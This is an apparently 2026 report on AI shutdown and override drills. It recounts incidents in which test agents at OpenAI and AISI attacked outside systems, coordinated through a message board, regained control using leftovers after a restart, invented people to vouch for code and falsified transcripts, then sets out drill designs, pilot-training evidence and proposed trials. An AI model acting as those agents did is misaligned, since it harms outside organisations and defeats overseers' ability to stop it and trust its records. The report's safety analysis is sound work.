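| 19–20 July | Gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research systems | After another alert, investigated and stopped the tests |

The staff on call on 27 June did the first two steps of an override fairly well. They noticed the activity, traced it to the right test, and even saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board. They went wrong at the third step, the decision. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

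Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. But we don't know how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed that month, so we can't tell whether they were careless or were applying a rule that had worked well.

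An override drill that ends once the agents have stopped gives operators no practice in deciding when it is safe to restart them. The decision to restart on 7 July was arguably worse than the first decision, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator control of the store. Staff closed the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

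### Nobody stopped the attack

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or around nine a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

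Agents gave each other work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Switching off that agent would not have recalled the work it had already handed out.

The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI's staff can't have ended them to stop the attack, because they didn't find suspicious activity until 19 July. Even then, they didn't connect it with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in three days earlier. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

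Stopping everything took even longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six processes the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. OpenAI also blocked the hacking test from running and cut the research environment's outgoing network connections. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work using the main model's family. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

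OpenAI spent some of those nine days deciding to stop more things, so the total doesn't show how fast its switches worked. But the last discovery suggests that the company lacked a complete list of what was running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it.

### An hour to stop, three days to notice

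The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop its own agents in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

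The agents did all this between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines, and the team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

That was fast, but the agents had already been active for about three days. Halving the time AISI took to notice would have saved about a day and a half, compared with half an hour from halving the time it took to stop them. AISI blames the delay partly on its monitoring, which was designed for general security and not for watching the test as it ran.

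AISI's one hour can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's nine days, because AISI had only one exercise to stop and its agents had not broken into its other systems. AISI's report also doesn't attribute the speed to rehearsal, so the case shows that people can stop agents within an hour, but not that drills helped them do it.

One agent's public messages also remained on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, after its run ended. They explained how to use accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI then had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

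### A stand-down drill, step by step

A stand-down drill is meant to find such remnants before a real emergency. Tsipursky's opinion article *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* outlines one for a broadband company whose support agent can change network settings and update customers' accounts. The drill is a proposal and has not been tested in a trial. The version below adds checks based on the July incidents.

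1. Set up the work. Staff give a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make and let it pass some of them to other agents. They include a notice to a contractor and an account update that are due later. A colleague lists every credential, scheduled action and helper agent.
2. Withdraw authority halfway. An authorised employee revokes the agent's access while it is still working and before that access would have expired anyway.
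3. Try the credentials. The colleague attempts to use each one and confirms that the system refuses it. She also looks for accounts that weren't on her list, like the 22 that OpenAI had to remove.
4. Wait for the scheduled actions. She watches the contractor's inbox and the customer's account until the due times have passed. If the notice is due the next morning, the drill lasts until the next morning.
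5. Look for delegated tasks. She checks which programs are still running and which are still sending requests to the AI model. Asking the first agent what it delegated isn't enough.
6. Compare the logs. She sets the agent's account of what it did beside records that it could not have changed.
7. Search for leftovers. She looks for stored keys, files and instructions that another agent could pick up.

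A drill that revokes the agent's access is a better test than one that tells the agent to stop. An agent is a model plus the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can still use those tools.

The agent's own records aren't good enough evidence that it stopped. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The changes were all small, and the agents made them because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts. But an investigator who relied on those transcripts would sometimes have read about a command that the agent never ran.

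A later agent can undo a stop by using what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator control. That material would still have been there if responders had ended every earlier agent but not cleared the store.

### Why one agent isn't enough

Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations must run the drill on agents working as a team. A little arithmetic supports this. Suppose that an order to stop reaches each agent with a probability of 99.9 percent. A drill with one agent would almost certainly succeed. With 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board, the chance that all of them stop is:

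- 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.30

There is a 70 percent chance that at least one of the 1,200 agents carries on. To be 95 percent sure of stopping them all, the order to stop could fail for only about one agent in 23,000. An organisation that tested agents one at a time would need about 70,000 successful stops in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its order was that reliable.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one missed server could leave a hundred agents running, which makes single tests even less informative. That risk also suggests making all agents go through one gateway to reach the network or the model, so that staff can close the gateway instead of reaching every agent separately. Staff then have to test whether agents can get around the gateway, as they could at OpenAI through the software store.

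### What the drill tests and whom it trains

A stand-down drill mainly tests technical controls. It shows whether revoking a credential works, whether doing so also stops scheduled actions, and whether the logs are reliable. An organisation could automate most of the drill and run it every night without a human operator, which would be worth doing. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure, but even half that share would be worrying.

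The drill does less to train people. The staff who run it learn where the controls are and how long each check takes, and they may discover that nobody on the night shift has permission to use the controls. But the drill is scripted. Someone tells the staff to stop the agent, so they practise only the fourth step. A company could pass such a drill every week, and its staff could still respond to an alert as OpenAI's did on 27 June.

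To practise recognising the trigger, on-call staff need realistic alerts whose meaning they don't know beforehand. Some should be harmless, and others should be serious but have a ready innocent explanation, such as "It's only the hacking test", which was true in June but still wasn't a reason to carry on. Old alerts would be useful if the staff haven't heard how they turned out.

Willingness to bear the cost is harder to practise. Suppose that pausing a run wastes $20,000 of computing time, and that an agent's break-in would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing a break-in is more than 1 in 500:

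- 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.002

Many of an employee's pauses under this rule will turn out to be needless. Of those made right at the threshold, 499 out of 500 would be needless. She needs to know that her managers expect this, even if a colleague objects when she interrupts his experiment for the fifth time.

Stopping a test agent disrupts almost nothing, so it can't show whether an operator would stop a run that a research team has waited weeks for. Managers could find out by occasionally having her pause a real run, after agreeing with the team to accept the loss. Real pauses would also show how long the work takes to restart, which is one of the things she has to weigh before stopping a run.

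### Half an hour to prove that an alert is false

OpenAI's monitoring now examines agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts summon staff at any hour. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. In signal detection terms, this lowers their criterion for stopping, because they now pause when in doubt. The rule also protects an employee who orders a needless pause, since she can cite it.

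An agent that acts once every two seconds takes 900 actions in half an hour, which could be far too many if it is deleting files. But in July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to wide control over several groups of machines. If an alert had come at the start, pausing the agents half an hour later would have prevented most of that spread.

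OpenAI says, based on its own reconstruction, that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But someone would still have had to act on the alert. The staff on 27 June also had an alert, and they found real activity but explained it as part of the test. The new rule would have helped them only if they had understood that they should pause even with that explanation. This is easy to miss on paper and would make a good subject for a drill.

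OpenAI wants to stop the fastest failures without waiting for a human decision. It is building a system to end tests when staff don't answer an alert quickly, and Axios quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Bainbridge also favours automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. People would still have to deal with ambiguous alerts, find whatever the automatic stop had missed and decide when to restart. Those tasks went badly in June and July, so automatic shutdown changes what staff should practise more than it removes the need for practice.

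### What governments ask for

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, which Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* covers most fully. The NCSC says that in an incident, organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately. It adds that besides ending the agent's process, staff may need to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying model.

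The advice covers much of what an override requires. It calls for named people responsible for an agent's activity, real-time monitoring in higher-risk uses, and tamper-proof logs where possible. It also suggests running experiments during office hours at first, when more people are around to watch. This is an easy way to notice problems sooner, though AISI's agents were active for about three days, from a Saturday to a Tuesday, before the alert.

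Turner mentions nothing in the advice about staff rehearsing a stop. An organisation could follow everything he describes and still not know whether the person named to use the emergency control could do so in the middle of the night. The advice is also voluntary.

In the United States, the debate is mostly about whether developers must have an off switch at all. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety. According to The Indian Express (2026), the panel will consider a "kill switch" for advanced AI and study ways to build one. About two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made such switches compulsory. The 2026 order doesn't yet require developers to install a switch or practise using one.

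Members of Congress have introduced several bills:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Late July 2026 | Make developers able to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September 2026 | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling agents |
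| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | 24 September 2026 | Keep people in control of complex AI systems, in its sponsor's words about its aim |

The Kill Switch Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off when necessary, but by 20 September The Indian Express was describing it as stalled. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro expected that the president might not sign any of these proposals for months.

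None of the provisions the two outlets describe would require staff to rehearse a shutdown. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest, because its standards for controlling agents could include drills. In this respect the American proposals resemble the EU AI Act, which requires a way to stop a system but does not say how often staff should practise using it.

If a government ordered a developer to shut down a model, the developer's customers would start at the fifth step, because their AI would already be gone and they would have no fault to notice or decision to make. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight. A stand-down drill would not prepare customers for this. They need a list of everything that depends on the model, a fallback for the most important work, and AI-off sessions to test whether the fallback works. For tasks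 that no person can do by hand, the fallback may have to be another company's model, and staff would need to try switching to it before they depend on it.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's draft safety framework of December 2023 recommended safety drills at least once a year. This was sensible, but a yearly drill would have done little to prepare staff for July 2026. Both the agents and the on-call staff who get alerts may change several times a year. A drill written in mid-2025 would probably not have included a thousand agents organising themselves on a message board.

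The August 2026 report sets out four changes to how OpenAI responds to incidents involving misaligned models. The company will define which kinds of behaviour trigger an escalation, set up a procedure for passing warnings on, specify which teams must take part, and clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. These changes address failures in June and July, when a warning got no further than the on-call staff and the leaders in charge didn't understand what the agents were doing.

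Rehearsal isn't among the four. That doesn't prove that OpenAI has stopped holding drills, but people who have only read an escalation procedure may not follow it under pressure, as happened with the airline pilots who had just been briefed on stalls. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly check whether its technical controls work, and it plans to have its own models attack its research environment continuously to find weaknesses. The staff who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm could be tested regularly too.

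## What would a sound drill programme look like, and how could it be tested?

Someone can be good at one part of an override and bad at another. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert of 27 June to the right test but wrongly let the test continue, and many of the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested noticed that an instrument was faulty but did not work out which one. A drill programme therefore needs several kinds of exercise, and the organisation running it needs a way to check whether they work.

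Take an invented example. Twelve operators staff the control room of a chemical plant where an AI sets the temperatures, pressures and flows. They work in four crews of three. Each operator on duty supervises her own section, so a colleague is unlikely to notice a fault she misses. All twelve have already learned to run their sections by hand. A year's programme for them could look like this:

| Part | Time per operator | What happens | Purpose |
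|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sequence | 10 minutes a month | She switches off a simulated AI, confirms that she controls the valves and checks the safety interlocks, always in the same order | To make the response quick and free of slips |
| Unannounced faults | Half a day in a simulator each quarter, shared with the false leads | A fault appears whose type, timing and severity she doesn't know | To practise noticing, diagnosing and deciding |
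| False leads | Part of the same half-day | The AI correctly handles an odd disturbance, or nothing happens | To practise leaving the AI alone |
| AI-off session | Two hours a month on the real plant, in calm conditions | She runs her section by hand | To keep her manual skill and her feel for the process |
| Debrief | After every exercise | She and an instructor go through what she saw and why she acted | To correct her understanding of the process |

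Each half-day in the simulator has five episodes, and a computer decides at random whether each one contains a fault. Over a year, each operator gets 20 episodes, about ten of them with faults. Stop-sequence practice and simulator sessions take each operator away from ordinary work for 18 hours a year, or 216 hours for all twelve. Some sessions should take place at night, because the plant also needs operators who can spot a fault at four in the morning.

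The quarterly interval is a starting point, based on rough estimates of how fast skills fade. The plant should change the interval once it has results from its own staff.

### What has worked for pilots

Aviation has trained people to supervise automation for decades, but its research on how to train them has gaps. In 2015, consultants for the UK Civil Aviation Authority searched roughly the previous ten years of research. According to the CAA's *Pilot training review* (2017), they found many studies that described a weakness in pilots' performance and recommended training to fix it, but few that covered how to design that training. They also listed the evaluation of training courses as a research gap.

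The consultants noted a growing preference for competence-based training, in which pilots finish when they can do the task rather than after a set number of hours. They saw this as a response to modern cockpits, where pilots cannot train for every possible event. Australia had used the approach for years, but the consultants found little evaluation of it there either.

*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a wider review for NASA, included research on surgeons, air traffic controllers, drivers and athletes, but it also found only a few strong studies of how to train pilots to monitor. The best evidence that training can change monitoring across a whole fleet came from a regional airline. Pilots in one fleet learned to agree beforehand what they would monitor and what they would say aloud, and the airline wrote these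 steps into its operating procedures. After a year, these pilots did better on several parts of their flight checks than pilots in another fleet given the usual teamwork training.

The two fleets may have differed in other ways, but a follow-up at a larger airline suggests that the change in procedures mattered. It compared the usual training with two versions of the new method, and pilots who learned the new steps without a change to their procedures did worst. The invented plant should therefore include what it drills in its daily procedures. At the start of a shift, for example, each operator could state which readings would make her take over from the AI.

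A smaller experiment shows how training can change what people do without making them safer. Eleven helicopter pilots learned to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from their target altitude. In a simulator, they made more of these calls than eleven untrained pilots, but they strayed from their altitude as often and as far. Managers who counted how often a plant's operators said the right words could easily mistake such a result for success.

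Some popular training methods have done badly. One project taught people to move their eyes across the instruments as expert pilots do, but their flying didn't improve, and they lost the pattern once the cues stopped. In a separate experiment, beginners who learned how the controls affect the aircraft did much better. Mumaw and colleagues also advise against training that urges pilots to be more vigilant, because lapses come more from distraction, fatigue and heavy workload than from a lack of effort.

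Useful practice needn't always be expensive. In an experiment with 36 private pilots, those who watched videos of flights and imagined themselves at the controls later understood their situation about as well as those who had practised in a simple simulator. Both groups did better than pilots with no training. Between simulator sessions, the plant's operators could watch recordings of past faults and predict what happens next. However, the pilots were fairly inexperienced, and neither kind of practice helped them manage their workload.

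The plant's own near misses are a good source of faults for the simulator. Mumaw and colleagues describe a hospital project that began with 80 cases in which children on ordinary wards had to return to intensive care. The researchers found five warning signs in the patients' records that staff had not recognised. The hospital taught staff about these signs, gave them a decision aid and had teams assess patients more often. A year later, such events had fallen by almost half, though training was only one of several changes and can't explain the whole reduction.

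### After the drill

Suppose an operator takes over from the AI after six minutes, when three would have been better. If the instructor tells her only that she was slow, she may try to act faster next time and take over when nothing is wrong. She needs to know that the outflow rose two minutes before the level did, and that she was watching only the level.

Mumaw and colleagues consider feedback on how a person reached a decision more valuable than feedback on the result. It can reveal a lucky success, such as an operator who blamed the right valve for the wrong reason. They recommend short cycles in which trainees learn how part of the system works, get a briefing, deal with a simulated situation and then discuss it. A second cycle with a similar situation lets them apply what they learned. If the briefing for the plant's unannounced faults hints at what will fail, the drill becomes a scripted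 one.

The debrief could begin with the operator's account of what she saw and when she became suspicious. The instructor then replays the recording, pauses it at the first sign of trouble and asks what each reading should have been if the AI had been working properly. In some studies covered by the NASA review, people who debriefed themselves in a structured way gained about as much as those debriefed by an expert. Self-debriefing would help a plant with few instructors, though an operator who has misunderstood the process may need someone else to point out her mistake.

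Correcting her during the episode would probably improve her performance sooner, but Mumaw and colleagues expect the learning to transfer better if feedback waits until the debrief, when she has time to think.

The direct evidence for debriefing is weaker than its reputation suggests. A European project called ESSAI trained eight two-pilot crews to notice problems, understand them and think ahead, and gave eight other crews ordinary simulator training. Only the first group improved. But their course combined a film, a classroom game, two simulator flights and a debrief with video, so we can't tell how much the debrief contributed. The project's reports also don't describe the debrief in detail.

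### Six measures

Each simulator episode can produce up to six results:

- **Time to notice** runs from the moment a fault first shows on the operator's screens until she reports that something is wrong.
- **Correct diagnosis** records whether she names the true cause, and whether she does so before or after taking control. Stopping the AI first is sometimes the right decision.
- **Time to a verified stop** runs from her report until a reading that the AI cannot alter confirms that it no longer moves the valves.
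- **Time to stable manual running** runs from the verified stop until the temperatures, pressures and levels have stayed within their limits for ten minutes.
- **Missed faults** are the share of fault episodes in which she reports nothing before the section reaches a safety limit.
- **Needless overrides** are the share of healthy episodes in which she takes control anyway.

Detection times are misleading without a count of missed faults. Suppose one operator notices all ten faults, in four minutes on average, and another notices only the five easiest, in two minutes on average. The second operator looks twice as fast because her average leaves out the five faults she missed.

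When an operator fails a drill, the instructor has to find out why. According to Gaube and colleagues, people can monitor an AI only if the relevant information is available and they detect it and interpret it correctly. If those conditions were met, the problem may lie in the operator's authority, skill or willingness to act.

The pattern of failures can help the plant work out their cause. If eleven of the twelve operators miss the same sticking valve, the screen probably doesn't show it clearly, and the plant should change the screen. If only one misses it, she probably needs more practice. If a whole crew diagnoses the fault but stops the AI late, their supervisor may expect them to phone an engineer first.

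### The operator behind the average

Suppose that eleven operators need 8 minutes to steady their section by hand and the twelfth needs 32. The average is 10 minutes:

- (11 × 8 + 32) / 12 = 10

If the next unit runs out of feed after 15 minutes, the plant is unsafe whenever the twelfth operator is on duty, even though the average makes it look safe. Averages can hide missed faults in the same way. If each operator faces ten faults, and eleven operators catch all of theirs while one misses six, the control room's miss rate is only 5 percent, but hers is 60 percent.

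A plant should therefore look at the slowest times and at each operator and crew separately. It should also compare day and night results, since the same twelve operators could do well during the day and badly before dawn.

But with only ten faults each, an operator may score badly by chance. Suppose all twelve operators are equally good and miss 10 percent of faults in the long run. Each has about a 7 percent chance of missing three or more of her ten, so there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the twelve will in a given year. If an operator misses three, that is a good reason to give her more episodes and see whether the problem persists.

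### What does a clean record prove?

Now suppose that an operator catches every fault in 30 independent drills. If her true miss rate were 10 percent, she would have had about a 4 percent chance of doing this:

- 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Thirty clean drills therefore rule out miss rates above roughly 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. The formula for a crew's run of passes gives the exact limit, but long records allow a simpler approximation. If p is the highest miss rate that n clean drills leave possible, then:

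- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It takes about 300 clean drills to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

At the invented plant, a year without a single miss would give 120 clean drills, which puts the control room's average miss rate below about 2.5 percent. But each operator would have done only ten of those drills. The rule of three slightly overstates the limit for so few drills, but the exact upper limit on an operator's miss rate is still 26 percent. At ten drills a year, an operator would need 30 years without a miss to bring that limit down to 1 percent, and the AI would have changed many times by then.

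Even these limits are too favourable if the drills repeat the same faults. Suppose that 20 kinds of real fault are equally likely, and the simulator contains only five of them. An operator who has learned those five could pass 30 drills in a row and still miss every fault of the other 15 kinds, or 75 percent of real faults. Her passes after the fifth add little evidence, because the drills were not independent tests of whether she can recognise a fault.

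Knowing the scenario in advance has the same effect. An operator who has heard from the previous crew that today's fault is a blocked sensor only has to confirm it. Even without a warning, she pays more attention in a simulator than on an ordinary shift, so her miss rate at work is probably higher than in the drill.

The plant can reduce the problem by keeping some faults out of training and using each in only one round of tests. Somebody other than the instructor should write these faults, and all twelve operators should face the same one within a few days, before they can tell each other about it. When the supplier updates the AI, the plant should write new faults, because the old results are from operators supervising a different system.

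### A trial of the drills themselves

The plant's records can show whether its operators are good, but not whether the drills made them so. They may have been good already, or improved because the screens did. To find out, researchers would have to assign operators at random to one of three groups:

1. No override drills.
2. Scripted drills.
3. Varied drills, in which faults come unannounced and some episodes contain none.

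All three groups should spend equal time in the simulator. The first group, which gets no drills, should spend it with an AI that works normally. Without that time, its operators might do worse simply because they don't know the simulator. After the trial, those operators could take whichever drill programme worked better.

The test comes six months after the last drill. To keep it a surprise, the researchers could invite operators to try a new display, then start the fault after an hour of normal running. Someone who was not involved in the training chooses a fault that no group has practised. The people who score the results don't know which group each operator was in. The main result is the share of operators who miss the fault, but the researchers should also record needless overrides in episodes without a fault.

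Before the test, each operator predicts how well she would handle a failure. Comparing her prediction with her result shows whether drills have made her overconfident. During the six months, the researchers record how often operators check the AI's work on ordinary shifts. If those who had drills check less than those who had none, the drills have made them complacent.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that half of the operators miss the fault after scripted drills and 30 percent miss it after varied ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the trial needs about 93 operators in each group, or 279 altogether. Colleagues talk to each other about drills, so the researchers should put everyone in a control room in the same group. That requires more people, because colleagues also tend to perform alike. With 12 operators in a room and a correlation of 0.05 between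 their results, the number needed grows by a factor of:

- 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55

Each group then needs about 144 operators, or 12 control rooms, which makes 36 rooms in all. Few companies have that many, so a regulator or an industry association would probably have to organise the trial. Testing every operator on several unfamiliar faults would reduce the number needed somewhat.

If varied drills beat scripted ones on this test, it would still be unclear, as in the Delft experiment, whether surprise or variety caused the improvement. Adding a fourth group that practises the same varied faults but knows beforehand what they will be could separate the two effects.

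Of two proposed studies on related questions, the trial with medical students that Hunter and colleagues outline would be much cheaper to run, since each student would spend only an hour answering 50 to 100 questions. The researchers would compare the groups' overall scores as well as their over-reliance on the AI, to see whether the drill made students reject good advice. An optional fourth group would get the same wrong advice without feedback, which would show whether the feedback matters.

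A short trial of a reliance drill with students would be a sensible first step. If the drill does nothing even in the short term, there would be little reason to pay for a longer trial. But an effect that appears within the hour may be gone by the next morning, and the students never have to take over a process.

Gan and Gan propose a study of whether using AI reduces people's skill. An organisation would introduce an automated checker to its teams in random order, so some teams would have used it for longer than others. The researchers would repeatedly test how well each team finds errors without it. Because the order is random, harder cases or a bad year would be unlikely to explain a decline that follows the checker's introduction. The researchers could also assign extra training at random to see whether it prevents the decline.

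Their study would follow people through months of real work, unlike the medical students' trial. But it tests whether people can still find a specified kind of error, while the drill trial tests whether practice helps with a failure they have never seen. Researchers could combine the two by assigning different kinds of drill to teams as each team starts using the AI. This would show how fast skill fades and which drills preserve it, though it would need even more teams.

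### When to spend the money elsewhere

Practice can't help if operators have too little time to use it. Suppose that the plant's AI can move a valve by 10 percentage points a minute and that a wrong move of 30 points is dangerous. Operators then have three minutes to step in. If even the best of them need five minutes to notice and diagnose the fault, more drills won't make the plant safe. Limiting the AI to 2 points a minute would give them 15 minutes, a gain that training is unlikely to match, though the AI would respond more slowly to a sudden rainstorm and might waste some product.

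Other faults call for an automatic limit. If a pressure should never exceed a certain value, the control system can block any setting that would push it higher, and no operator has to notice the fault. A simpler system helps when operators have time to intervene but can't understand what the AI is doing. If the AI changes 20 settings at once and experienced operators can't explain its moves even after good training, the plant could let it control only the few settings that bring most of the benefit.

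Mumaw and colleagues similarly argue that pilots' performance depends on procedures and cockpit design as well as training. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time human oversight of systems with many interacting agents may not be feasible, and that developers may have to build guardrails into them before deployment.

Practice also brings diminishing returns. In the illustration by Gan and Gan, staff who can catch 50 percent of errors without their automated checker would need 3.4 times as much skill to catch 90 percent, and 6.3 times as much to catch 99 percent. With a target that strict, it may be cheaper to buy a second, independent checker or to delay decisions until the first one works again.

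The order in which a plant buys its safeguards can matter too. Suppose the AI develops a dangerous fault once every five years, operators miss 20 percent of these faults, and each missed fault costs $10 million. Without any safeguards, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A drill programme that halves the misses saves $200,000 a year. An automatic limit that stops nine out of ten faults saves $360,000 a year. If each safeguard costs $100,000 a year, each looks worthwhile on its own.

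But once the plant has the limit, its expected loss is only $40,000 a year, and the drills would save just $20,000 of that. On these numbers, the plant should buy the limit and skip most of the drills. If a missed fault cost $100 million, the drills would save $200,000 a year even with the limit in place, and the plant should pay for both. It should then drill its operators mainly on the faults the limit doesn't stop.
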